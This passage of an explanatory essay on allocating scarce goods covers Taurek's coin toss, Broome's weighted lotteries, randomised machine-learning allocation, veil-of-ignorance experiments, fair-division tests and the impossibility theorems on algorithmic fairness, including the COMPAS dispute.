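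The rules also require different amounts of knowledge. To rank patients by waiting time, the doctor only needs to know when each one started waiting. To find the worst-off patient, she must predict what will happen to each one without treatment. To find the patient who would gain the most, she must also predict what will happen with treatment, and she will see only one of the two outcomes for each patient. Das notes that past records may contain few people of a particular type who received a particular service, which makes predictions for them less reliable.

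### Taurek's coin

If there are objections to every reason for choosing one patient over another, perhaps the doctor should leave the choice to chance. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, defended this idea in a case where most people find it hard to accept. David needs the whole supply of a drug to survive, while five other people need only a fifth of it each. Taurek denied that there is a duty to save the five merely because there are more of them. He was inclined to toss a coin, which would give all six an even chance. His interpreters disagree about whether he thought anyone was obliged to toss it. John T. Sanders explains that tossing the coin shows equal concern for what each person stands to lose, and that Taurek's reasoning would still support it with one person on one side and ten billion on the other.

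Taurek thought that losses to different people do not add up to a larger loss that anyone suffers. Each of the five would lose only one life, just as David would.

He also argued from what people may do for themselves. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) restates the argument with two strangers, X and Y, where we can save either X's life or Y's arm. If Y were choosing, he would be morally permitted to save his own arm. What we ought to do must be the same as what Y ought to do. So it cannot be true that we ought to save X's life. In the hospital, the parallel argument would be that B would be permitted to keep the treatment if he owned it, so the doctor has no duty to give it to A.

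Parfit questions the second step, asking whether some difference between us and Y could mean that we ought to save X's life although Y need not. One obvious difference is that the arm belongs to Y. Anyone who accepts Scheffler's agent-centred prerogative can say that Y may give his own interests extra weight, while a bystander has no such excuse. The doctor has even less excuse, since she will not lose any years herself and the treatment is not hers. Parfit also argued that numbers matter because of equal concern, since if each person counts for one, more people count for more. Gregory Kavka took the same side in *The Numbers Should Count* (1979).

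Another argument for saving the five starts from one member of the group, Ann. Saving David is no better than saving Ann, and saving Ann with four others is better than saving Ann alone, so saving all five seems better than saving David. Taurek could reply that "no better" does not mean "exactly equal in value", so saving the five can be better than saving Ann without being better than saving David. This reply makes his position consistent but gives no reason to accept it.

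The public mostly disagrees with Taurek. Arora, Savulescu and colleagues (2016), in *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, asked people whether to send a lifeboat to a sinking vessel with one passenger or to another with five, and 88 of 90 chose the five. Savulescu adds that it would be rational to agree in advance to always save the larger group. Someone equally likely to be any of the six people would have a five in six chance of survival under that policy, but only an even chance if rescuers tossed a coin.

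As a compromise between these two procedures, a rescuer could draw one of the six names at random and save everyone in that person's group. David would then have a one in six chance of survival, and each of the others would have five in six. On average 4⅓ people would survive, compared with three under the coin toss and five if the rescuer always saved the larger group. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, likewise denies that we have to choose between caring about numbers and caring about equal chances.

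Taurek's argument suits private rescuers better than hospitals. The notes *Taurek's Three Arguments* point out that he was interested in what benevolence requires. A doctor who allocates a public hospital's treatment must also ask what she owes each patient, so she needs an account of the patients' claims.

### Chances in proportion to claims

John Broome argues in *Fairness* (1990) that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to a cake, each should get half. But a kidney can't be divided, so if they have equal claims to one, Broome proposes giving them equal chances of getting it. The chance gives some "surrogate satisfaction" to the claim of the person who loses.

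In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) distinguish claims from benefits and rights. When someone chooses the larger of two benefits, the smaller one gives no grounds for objection. A right settles what must happen without any comparison between people. Someone whose claim loses to a stronger one can still have a complaint, especially if he had no chance of receiving the good.

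When claims are unequal, Broome recommends a weighted lottery, in which stronger claims get better chances. He argues that if exactly equal claims require equal chances, it is implausible that a slightly weaker claim should get no chance. The lottery with chances of 50, 20 and 30 per cent would satisfy him if the strength of a claim were the number of years the patient would gain.

Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can produce a very unfair result. In his example, one patient will die without a medicine and another will only lose a finger. If the second patient has even a very small chance, he will sometimes win. Broome can reply that fairness is only one moral consideration, and that saving the life may outweigh it. But this doesn't fully answer Hooker, who thinks the result would be unfair, not merely wasteful.

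James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood (2015) raised the more practical objection that we have almost no way to calculate the weights. Suppose claims depend on need, and the doctor measures need by how far each patient's expected life without treatment falls short of some standard. With a standard of ten years, A, B and C fall short by 9, 10 and 8, so B's chance of treatment is 37 per cent. With a standard of three years, they fall short by 2, 3 and 1, and B's chance rises to 50 per cent. Neither standard is obviously right. A defender can reply that a requirement may be real even if we cannot measure it exactly. That reply protects the theory, but the programmer still has to choose specific weights.

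Other critics object that the theory is purely comparative. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that if all the candidates get the same amount, fairness is perfectly achieved, even if that amount is nothing. A doctor who threw the treatment away would therefore be perfectly fair to patients with equal claims. She would be doing something terrible, but Broome would have to explain why without appealing to fairness. *Fairness between Competing Claims* argues that fairness itself must include some requirement to satisfy the claims.

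Survey evidence suggests that people want lotteries mainly when the candidates have similar prospects. Arora and colleagues recruited 109 people online, most of them American, and asked them to choose between two newborn babies when there was only one intensive care bed. Respondents could admit the baby with the better outlook, admit the other one, or toss a coin. Two-thirds tossed the coin when one baby would live for 40 years and the other for 41. When one baby had a 20 per cent chance of survival and the other 60 per cent, 93 per cent of respondents admitted the baby with the better chance.

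A strict maximiser would never have tossed the coin, and Broome would give the weaker claim some chance even when the gap was wide. But the survey did not offer a weighted lottery, and it treated both babies as equally in need. We can therefore learn little from it about a patient like B, who will gain least but has most to fear.

### Lotteries for machine predictions

Jain and colleagues think many machine-learning systems that allocate scarce goods should do so partly at random. These systems usually score each person and serve the highest scorers first until the good runs out. Someone just below the cut-off would get nothing however many times the system ran. Broome's argument applies if that person has a claim to the good.

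The scores are also uncertain. In a standard dataset for predicting income, 95 per cent of people share their recorded features with both high earners and low earners, so a model cannot tell which group they belong to. The same mistake can affect someone many times. Over 60 per cent of the hundred largest American companies buy hiring tools from one vendor, HireVue, so an applicant whom its software underrates may be rejected by many employers. A lottery makes it less likely that every employer will reject the same people.

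To meet Hooker's objection, Jain and colleagues propose a partial lottery. Suppose there are 400 applicants for 100 places. The allocator could give 50 places to the people with the highest scores, then draw lots for the other 50 among the next 100 people, with better chances for higher scores. In their simulations, this usually loses little of the expected benefit. In one case, when there were more than two decision-makers, giving up 2 per cent of the expected benefit reduced by more than 20 per cent the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected.

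They also tested the idea on records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland who had received no help from employment programmes, aiming to pick out those who would stay unemployed for at least a year. On average, 63.3 per cent of the quarter with the highest scores stayed unemployed that long, and the partial lottery reduced this success rate by just 0.8 per cent.

Another method uses disagreement between models to decide who enters the lottery. The researchers trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data. People whom all 11 versions ranked in the top quarter got a place automatically, and everyone else got a chance that depended on how many versions chose them. For one type of model, this randomised 32 per cent of the places with a loss of only 0.2 per cent.

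These losses are very small, but they measure how well the system finds people in need, not how much good the help would do. If a training course helped some people far more than others, a lottery could waste more of the course's value than the Swiss figures suggest.

Uncertainty alone is also a weak argument for a lottery. The doctor may be wrong that A will gain ten years and C six, but if those are her best estimates, she should still expect A to gain more. Jain and colleagues respond that a lottery may not sacrifice any benefit, because the estimates are too imprecise to show that there is one to lose. This is convincing for near ties, but less so for ten years against six. The argument about repeated mistakes is stronger, because it gives even someone who rejects Broome's theory a reason to randomise. It applies best when many employers or landlords use the same model.

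A partial lottery also requires choosing a rule. If the doctor ranks the patients by gain and lets only the top two into the draw, A has a 62.5 per cent chance, C has 37.5 per cent, and B, the sickest of the three, has none. The expected gain rises to 8.5 years.

Jain and colleagues would not use lotteries in criminal trials, because defendants are not competing for a verdict and each has a right to a decision on the facts. They also reject the idea that human inconsistency already provides enough randomness. Officials may well disagree about the same file, but their mistakes tend to fall on people who already face prejudice.

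### Combining principles, one good at a time

In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009), Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel argued that no single principle covers everything that matters. They sorted eight simple principles into four groups: treating people equally, favouring the worst-off, maximising total benefits, and promoting social usefulness. Segal uses the same groups in *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?* Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel proposed the complete lives system, which gives priority to younger people who have not yet lived a full life. It also considers prognosis and the number of lives saved, and uses lotteries. In some emergencies it favours people whose work will save others, such as those who make a vaccine. It does not include waiting time or treating the sickest first.

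Anyone who combines principles has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose the doctor scores her patients from 0 to 1 on gain, need and waiting time, and A and B joined the list on the same day.

- On gain, A scores 1, C scores ⅓ and B scores 0.
- On need, B scores 1, A scores ½ and C scores 0.
- On waiting time, C scores 1 and the others score 0.

If all three principles count equally, A wins with 1.5 points. C wins if waiting time counts double, and B wins if need counts triple instead. A scheme that includes every consideration can therefore favour any of the patients, depending on the weights, which the principles don't determine.

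Institutions do not usually get their weights from a general theory. In *Local Justice* (1992), Jon Elster studied how bodies such as transplant services and draft boards share out scarce goods and burdens, and found that they use many different principles. Some go by waiting time, lotteries, age or status. Others go by welfare, and Das distinguishes three versions of this approach: helping those with the greatest need, those who will be best off afterwards, or those who will gain most.

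The last two versions both put A first, so these three patients do not show how the versions differ. A fourth patient who would live 9 years without treatment and 12 with it would be best off afterwards but would gain only 3 years. Das suggests that some selective schools choose pupils by how well they will do afterwards, whether or not the school adds much. Medics doing battlefield triage instead treat the soldiers who would gain most, passing over both those who will recover anyway and those whom nobody can save.

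Priorities can differ even within one hospital. Segal reports that livers go first to the patients most likely to die within three months, while kidneys go first to those who have waited longest. This is probably because dialysis can keep many kidney patients alive while they wait. Emergency departments use both approaches, treating urgent cases first and everyone else in order of arrival.

Das cautions that people who design algorithms tend to borrow their aims from economics, such as the highest total welfare or the best result for the worst-off person, when the institution they work for may have different priorities. Formal theory of fair division is of limited help because it usually assumes that everyone has equal priority, and here the question is who should come first.

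Elster describes what institutions do, but local practice can be unjust. Das recalls the Seattle committee that decided who would get dialysis in the 1960s and relied heavily on its own ideas of social worth. He also notes that decisions which each seem just in their own setting can together seriously disadvantage one group. A family might miss out on housing, school places and medical care, each for a different respectable reason.

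### Choosing a rule behind a veil

Perhaps people could choose the rule fairly if they did not know how it would affect them. John Rawls called this the veil of ignorance, and designed it for choosing the principles of a whole society. Suppose you will be one of the three patients but don't know which. Rawls thought people behind the veil would make the worst possible outcome as good as they could. You would then want the doctor to treat B, because everyone would get at least a year. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest average. That means treating A, which gives you an average of 4⅓ years, compared with 3 if the doctor treats C and 2⅓ if she treats B.

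The philosopher Lara Buchak also uses a veil but reaches a third principle, as *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) explains. Her principle weights each position by its rank. Treating B instead of A gives the person in the worst position one more year and the person in the best position seven fewer, so the principle favours B only if the worst position has more than seven times the weight of the best. C loses on all three views because the calculation leaves out how long she has waited.

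Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested what people choose in practice. The researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, recruited 2,508 people in Britain for five online studies and kept 2,101 after exclusions. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, in which some members had much richer fields than others. The other three members were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human. Participants chose one of two principles for an AI assistant that would help the group. The assistant would either help the most disadvantaged members or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the richest fields. Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose.

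| Study | What was different | People analysed | Effect of the veil on the odds of choosing to help the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 209 | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 776 | 2.6 times as high |
| 3 | Played as a live game | 707 | 2.2 times as high |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 times as high |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | No significant effect |

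The two large studies give the most reliable estimates, and they show a much smaller effect than the first study. The fifth study suggests that wording matters, since its participants saw the same bar charts without being told that one principle would help the "most disadvantaged". But it was small and may have missed a modest effect.

The researchers then gave participants a new position at random and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept to that choice when it would cost them money, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. The veil had no such effect on people who had chosen the largest harvest. Of those who had chosen it from behind the veil, 29 per cent kept to it when it went against their interests, compared with 33 per cent of those who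 had known their position.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that the veil makes people think about fairness, not just act cautiously. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness explained 51.2 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk explained 6.5 per cent. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, and people who help the worst-off may naturally describe this as fair, so the choice and the stated reason may partly measure the same thing.

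No other team seems to have published a direct replication, and related studies have had conflicting results. Arora and colleagues reworded two of their questions so that respondents imagined having a sick baby without knowing its prognosis, but the rewording made no significant difference. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman reported in 2019 that reasoning behind a veil leads people to favour the greater good, which is closer to Harsanyi's prediction than to Rawls's.

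Part of the explanation may be the options researchers offer. Participants in the harvesting game could choose only between helping the worst-off and maximising the total. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer offered four principles for distributing income in an earlier veil experiment with 34 groups of students. Only one group agreed to make the lowest income as high as possible, one agreed to maximise the average, and 23 agreed to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

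In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated that experiment with groups of AI agents built on language models. Of 33 groups, 29 chose the average with a guaranteed minimum. The result depended on the model and on the language of the instructions. With Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose to raise the lowest income as far as possible, compared with 4 of 33 with American models. When the instructions were in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 of 34 in English. An organisation that asked such agents to choose its allocation rule would therefore partly determine the rule by its choice of model.

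A guaranteed minimum appeals to people because it protects the worst-off without ignoring everyone else, but somebody has to set it. If the doctor must leave every patient with at least a year, she has to treat B. If there is no minimum, she treats A, because that gives the highest average. Another of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's principles maximises the average while limiting the gap between the best-off and the worst-off. Under that principle, with a limit of eight years, she treats C.

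## Can one rule satisfy every formal test of fairness?

The doctor with three patients had to choose weights that no principle settled. Another approach avoids choosing weights and instead requires the result to pass tests that a program can check by arithmetic. Researchers in fair division have devised tests for sharing several goods among people who value them differently, and researchers in algorithmic fairness have devised tests for comparing how a score treats different groups, such as men and women. In both fields, tests that sound reasonable on their own can conflict with one another or be impossible to meet, so no rule can pass all of them in every case.

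### Envy and equal shares

Suppose n people have to share a set M of indivisible goods. Person i values a set of goods S at vᵢ(S) and receives the share Aᵢ. Unless otherwise stated, values are additive, which means a set is worth the sum of the values of the goods in it.

- An allocation is envy-free if vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every two people i and j, so nobody values another person's share above their own.
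- It is proportional if vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M)/n for every person i, so everyone gets at least one nth of the total value, by their own valuation.

Envy-freeness is a stricter test than proportionality. If a person values her own share at least as much as each of the n shares, it is worth at least 1/n of the total to her, which is what proportionality requires. But a proportional allocation can leave envy. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one of three people values four goods at 10, 6, 6 and 8. If she gets the first good, she has exactly a third of the total value of 30, but she will envy anyone who gets both of the goods she values at 6, since together they are worth 12 to her.

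When two people want the same good and only one can have it, the other gets a share worth nothing, envies the person who got it, and falls short of half the total. No rule can prevent this. A coin toss gives both people the same prospects beforehand, but the loser will still envy the winner. Destroying the good would remove the envy, but theorists usually exclude this solution by requiring that every good go to somebody. Broome's critics raised a similar problem with his theory, complaining that it would count giving everyone nothing as perfectly fair.

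Some fairness tests conflict even when each can be met on its own. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) discusses equitability, which in its strict form requires everyone to value their own share equally. In the paper's example, one person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. If the first person gets the third good and the second person gets the first good, each values their own share at 35, but the first person would rather have the other's share, which they value at 45.

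### Taking turns

Since envy is sometimes unavoidable, researchers ask how much of it a rule can prevent. An allocation is envy-free up to one good if, whenever one person envies another, the other's share contains a good whose removal would end the envy.

A simple rule always achieves this. People take turns in a fixed order, and each picks the good they value most among those left. To see why it works, consider any two people, Ines and Jack, where Ines picks before Jack.

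- Ines doesn't envy Jack. Whatever Jack took in a given round was still available when Ines picked in that round, so she values her own pick at least as much. This holds in every round, so it holds for their whole shares.
- Jack may envy Ines, because she had the first pick. Set that pick aside and compare his first pick with her second, his second with her third, and so on. In each pair, Jack chose before Ines, so he values his pick at least as much as hers. He therefore doesn't envy what remains of her share.

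The same argument applies to any other pair, so the allocation is envy-free up to one good. But it may still be worse than it needs to be. Suppose two people value three items as follows.

| | Item a | Item b | Item c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

If person 1 picks first, she takes a, person 2 takes b, and person 1 takes c. Person 2 values his own share at 4 and hers at 5 + 1 = 6, so he envies her. Removing item a from her share would end his envy, as the proof guarantees. If person 2 picks first instead, he takes a, she takes b, and he takes c. She values her own share at 3 and his at 7, so she envies him.

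But giving a to person 1 and both b and c to person 2 is envy-free. Person 1 values her share at 6 and his at 4, and person 2 values each share at 5. The total value is 11, the same as when person 1 picked first, so avoiding envy does not reduce the total.

One rule that finds this division is to maximise the product of the two people's values. The product is 6 × 5 = 30 for the envy-free division and 7 × 4 = 28 when person 1 picks first. As Amanatidis and colleagues explain, this rule always gives envy-freeness up to one good, and it never leaves a way to improve one person's share without making somebody else's worse. But the allocator has to know how much each person values every good, which isn't necessary when people take turns picking.

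Envy-freeness up to one good is also rather weak, since the good it sets aside may be as valuable as a house. A stricter version requires that removing any good from the other person's share, even the least valuable, would end the envy. The allocation fails this version when person 1 picks first, because person 1's share would still be worth 5 to person 2 without item c.

For years, nobody knew whether some allocation would always pass the stricter test. In *EFX Need Not Exist*, Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026) gave a case of three people and eight goods in which every allocation fails. They first found such a case by computer search, then built a more symmetrical one that people can check by hand. The values in their case are not additive, because the goods overlap in what they provide, just as a second umbrella adds little to the first. With additive values, some allocation always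 passes for three people, but the question remains open for four or more. For three people with any values, some allocation that leaves out at most one good also passes, so wasting a good can again make an allocation look fairer.

### A guaranteed minimum

Another test uses each person's maximin share, which is the most value she could guarantee herself if she divided the goods into n shares and had to take the worst one. An allocation passes if each person gets at least her maximin share.

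In the three-item example, person 1 would put a on one side and b and c on the other. The worse side is worth 4 to her, so that is her maximin share. The same division gives person 2 two sides worth 5 each, so his maximin share is 5. He gets less than his share when person 1 picks first, but he gets it in the envy-free division.

A person's maximin share never exceeds her proportional share, because the worst of n shares can't be worth more than the average. With one good and two people, each person's maximin share is zero, since one of the shares has to be empty. Both people therefore receive at least their maximin share, whoever gets the good.

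Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang showed that even this modest guarantee can fail with three people. Researchers therefore look for the largest fraction of the maximin share that a rule can guarantee everyone. The largest fraction known to be possible for any number of people is 7/9. *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations* (Ezra and Garbuz, 2026) uses a case with four people and eleven goods to show that no rule can guarantee more than 20/21.

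The problem becomes less serious as the number of people grows. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *(1-ε)-MMS Allocations*, proved that the fraction a rule can guarantee approaches 1, and report that Feige and Grinberg independently proved the same result for goods. However, Lin and colleagues' bound improves extremely slowly, so it is little help to an agency with a few hundred applicants.

These weaker tests do not help settle the hospital case. If there is one treatment and three patients, every maximin share is zero, and removing the treatment from the recipient's share would end everyone's envy. Treating A, B or C therefore passes both tests but fails envy-freeness and proportionality. The standard tests assume equal claims, so they suit siblings dividing an inheritance much better than patients with different needs.

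People seem to care about the differences between these tests. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that language models favour the stricter tests even more strongly than people do.

### Why error rates differ between groups

Public agencies usually have many applicants for one kind of good and try to find those with the strongest claims. Suppose a housing agency flags some applicants for priority. For any group of applicants, we can define four quantities.

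- p is the share of the group who are truly in need, often called the base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are truly in need. It measures the precision of the flag.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people in need whom the agency fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people not in need whom the agency flags anyway.

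These quantities are not independent. In a group of N people, pN are in need, and the agency flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them correctly. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. There are (1 − p)N people who are not in need. Dividing the wrong flags by this number gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this identity to study crime predictions, but it holds for any way of flagging people. Suppose the agency has two groups of 1,000 applicants, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both.

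| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share in need (p) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People in need | 500 | 200 |
| In need and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Not in need but flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People not in need | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The flag is equally precise in both groups, and the agency misses the same share of people in need in each. But a person who is not in need is four times as likely to get priority in group 1 as in group 2.

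The agency could try to equalise the false positive rates, but every way of doing so has a drawback. It cannot raise the rate in group 2 to 0.20 at the same precision, because it would need 640 correct flags to go with 160 wrong ones, and only 200 people in that group are in need. It could lower the rate in group 1 to 0.05 by cancelling three-quarters of the flags there at random, but it would then miss 400 of the 500 people in need instead of 100. Or it could wrongly flag another 120 people in group 2. This would equalise both error rates, but only half of the flagged people in group 2 would then be in need, and the extra places would go to people who could manage without them.

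### The impossibility theorems

The modern debate began with COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that black and white defendants rated high risk were equally likely to reoffend.

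ProPublica and Northpointe were both broadly right about the numbers. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, where 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. She showed that when base rates differ, a high-risk rating with the same PPV in both groups cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates. Given the equal PPV that Northpointe was defending, some form of the imbalance that ProPublica found was unavoidable.

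In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They considered three conditions, which are easiest to follow if the score is an estimated probability of being in need.

- Calibration within groups means that, in each group, 70 per cent of the people who score 0.7 are in need, and likewise for every other score.
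- Balance for the positive class means that people in need have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class means that people not in need have the same average score in both groups.

Let y be the average score of people in need and x the average score of people not in need. By the two balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. By calibration, the average score in each group equals its base rate, so p₁ = p₁y + (1 − p₁)x for group 1, and p₂ = p₂y + (1 − p₂)x for group 2. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

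p₁ − p₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(y − x).

If the base rates differ, y − x must equal 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, everyone in need must score 1 and everyone else 0.

A score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect, so that the agency knows exactly who is in need, or if base rates are equal. With equal base rates, the agency could give everybody the same score, although this would be useless for choosing between them. Yes-or-no flags have another narrow exception, because if every flag is correct, the false positive rate is zero in both groups however many people the agency misses. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

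The theorems apply to human judgement as much as to formulas. A caseworker's decisions about which applicants are in need also have a precision and two error rates, connected by the same identity. Replacing a fixed rule with judgement might reduce the errors, but it cannot remove the conflict unless almost no errors remain. The impossibility results are therefore a poor argument for preferring judgement to rules.

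Agencies can equalise error rates by using a different cut-off for each group. In a worked example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a common cut-off of 0.50 gives false positive rates of 26.7 per cent in group A and 9.3 per cent in group B, and false negative rates of 28.2 and 52.6 per cent. Lowering group B's cut-off to 0.30 brings its false positive rate to 26.9 per cent and its false negative rate to 26.6 per cent. But the probability that a flagged person has the predicted outcome then differs between the groups, as the identity requires, and a person who scores 0.40 is flagged only in group B.

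### Removing the protected attribute

A program is not guaranteed to be impartial just because its data leave out attributes that laws and policies often protect, such as race or sex. COMPAS does not ask about race, and it was still at the centre of the dispute.

Other features, called proxies, can stand in for the missing one. Suppose 90 per cent of group 1 live in the north of a city and only 10 per cent of group 2 do. A formula that prioritises everyone in the north will prioritise nine times as large a share of group 1 as of group 2, even with no record of who is in which group. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues already assumes that the rule is not given the group directly, because the rule can reach the same results through the features it is given.

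Deleting the postcode would leave other proxies, such as schools, employers and combinations of harmless-looking answers. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if base rates differ, features that contain no information about group membership, either overall or among people with the same outcome, also contain no information about the outcome. This is because, if need is more common in group 1, evidence that someone is in need is usually also evidence that he belongs to group 1. Removing only some of the group information preserves some predictive value, but this trade-off gets worse as the difference in base rates grows.

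Deleting an attribute can also hurt the people it was meant to protect. Chouldechova mentions early findings that another American risk score was calibrated by race but not by sex. If women reoffend less often than men with the same record, a score that ignores sex will exaggerate the women's risk, and including sex would help them. Sharad Goel makes a similar argument in a talk abstract in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, and adds that requiring equal error rates can also harm the groups it is supposed to help.

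### Is every test a requirement of fairness?

The theorems rule out fairness only if a fair rule must pass every test. Brian Hedden (2021) examined eleven statistical criteria in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* and argued that none, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fair prediction.

His argument uses coins. Each person receives a coin at random, with a label that correctly states its chance of landing heads. A program predicts how each person's single toss will land. It reports the label as the score, and predicts heads if the label is above 0.5. This seems perfectly fair, and nobody could make a better prediction. People then go into two rooms, which represent social groups. The table gives one set of labels for which the argument works.

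| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 12 people at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 people at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Expected number of heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Number predicted to land heads | 12 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

Although the base rates are equal, the program violates ten of the eleven criteria and satisfies only calibration. Being in room B makes no difference to how the program treats anyone. Its error rates are higher in room B because the coins there are harder to predict. Hedden allows that unequal error rates may still be evidence of unfairness, and so might prompt an auditor to examine how a score works, but he claims they neither constitute unfairness nor guarantee it. His argument is about predictions, and he accepts that people can use a fair prediction unfairly.

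*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) also argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. The housing example gives this view some support. If another 800 comfortably housed people in group 2 applied and the agency flagged none of them, the group's false positive rate would fall from 5 to 2.5 per cent without any change in how the agency treated the earlier applicants.

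Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that Hedden's example is unlike most real predictions. We can measure a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it many times, but we can't repeat a defendant's life, so a program estimates his risk from what similar people did. They argue that this conflicts with a person's claim to be treated as an individual, and that fairness may then require something more, such as equal error rates.

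Given this objection, Hedden's coin example shows only that the criteria are not necessary for every fair prediction. One of them could still be necessary for predictions about people based on other people's records. But equal error rates might not answer the complaint. If the agency misjudges an applicant because of what similar people did, it doesn't treat her any more as an individual by misjudging the other group equally often. At most, equal error rates spread such mistakes more evenly between the two groups.

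Even calibration may not be a general requirement. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that violating it is unfair in some cases but not in others. They conclude that when fairness requires a particular test in one case, we can infer little about other cases. If they are right, an agency has to justify its choice of test using the details of the decision it is making.

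### Choosing among the tests

Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Her theorem shows which tests cannot be satisfied together, but an agency still has to decide which ones to give up.

Which fairness test matters most depends partly on who suffers from each kind of mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false positive rates matter most for detention, where a false positive means a person is held unnecessarily. For a screening test that leads to a second examination, equal false negative rates may matter more. A doctor who applies one cut-off to everyone needs calibrated scores.

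Priority for housing is more like screening than detention, because a person wrongly given priority benefits from the mistake. The people who lose are those in need who go without housing, and they may belong to either group. So if housing is meant for people in need, equal false negative rates are easier to defend than equal false positive rates. But an agency that allocated housing by waiting time would have no reason to measure either rate.

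Another test, statistical parity, requires the agency to flag the same share of each group. A perfect flag in the housing example would pick out 50 per cent of group 1 and 20 per cent of group 2, so it would fail. It would also fail the four-fifths rule from American employment law, under which a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's counts as evidence of adverse impact. Someone who thinks that past injustice caused the difference in need may accept these unequal rates, since the group in greater need gets more help. The same person might see parity as a reasonable aim for jobs or university places.

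All these tests depend on measuring the outcome correctly, but agencies see only records of need. A person who avoids hospitals will have few emergency visits even if he is very ill. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues of hiring data that had been resampled to equalise the base rates. The groups appeared to reach parity by the usual measures, but a gap of about 10 per cent remained when the researchers used data from audit studies. The same paper evaluates its interventions in eight domains on several measures, because a single measure can hide what an agency has given up.

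Reporting more measures doesn't remove the need to choose which differences between groups matter. Matsui Smola and Smola's main result is that no finite checklist can certify a program as fair. If the two groups' data differ at all, the groups can match on every measure in the list and still differ on another, even when base rates are equal. The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it treats any difference between the groups as potentially unfair. Two groups might differ only in how many members own bicycles, and few people would think a housing agency had to correct for that.

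The agency must also decide which groups to compare. In the textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat this as a moral question. Suppose there are 100 young men, 100 young women, 100 old men and 100 old women, all equally in need, and a program flags only the young men and the old women. It flags half of each sex and half of each age group. An auditor who compared only the sexes and the age groups would find perfect parity, although no old man or young woman had any chance of a home.

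## Why does a written rule still need judgement to apply it?

An agency may choose compatible fairness tests, decide which groups to compare, and write a rule that passes them. Its staff or software must still apply the rule to people whose circumstances nobody considered when writing it.

Even "first come, first served", which seems like the easiest rule to apply, takes more than knowing when each person arrived. Imagine a queue at a deli counter. One customer has dropped his spoon and wants another, a diabetic woman comes in who urgently needs sugar, and a man walks up to join his wife, who is already ordering. The cashier has to judge whether each of them should wait in line.

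### When a rule misses its purpose

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains why this happens. People make a rule to serve a purpose, which he calls its justification, but the rule picks out cases by a feature that usually, but not always, goes with that purpose. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the purpose of a queue might be to hand things out in an efficient and orderly way while treating everyone's claim as equal. Order of arrival usually serves this purpose, but it can fail in two ways.

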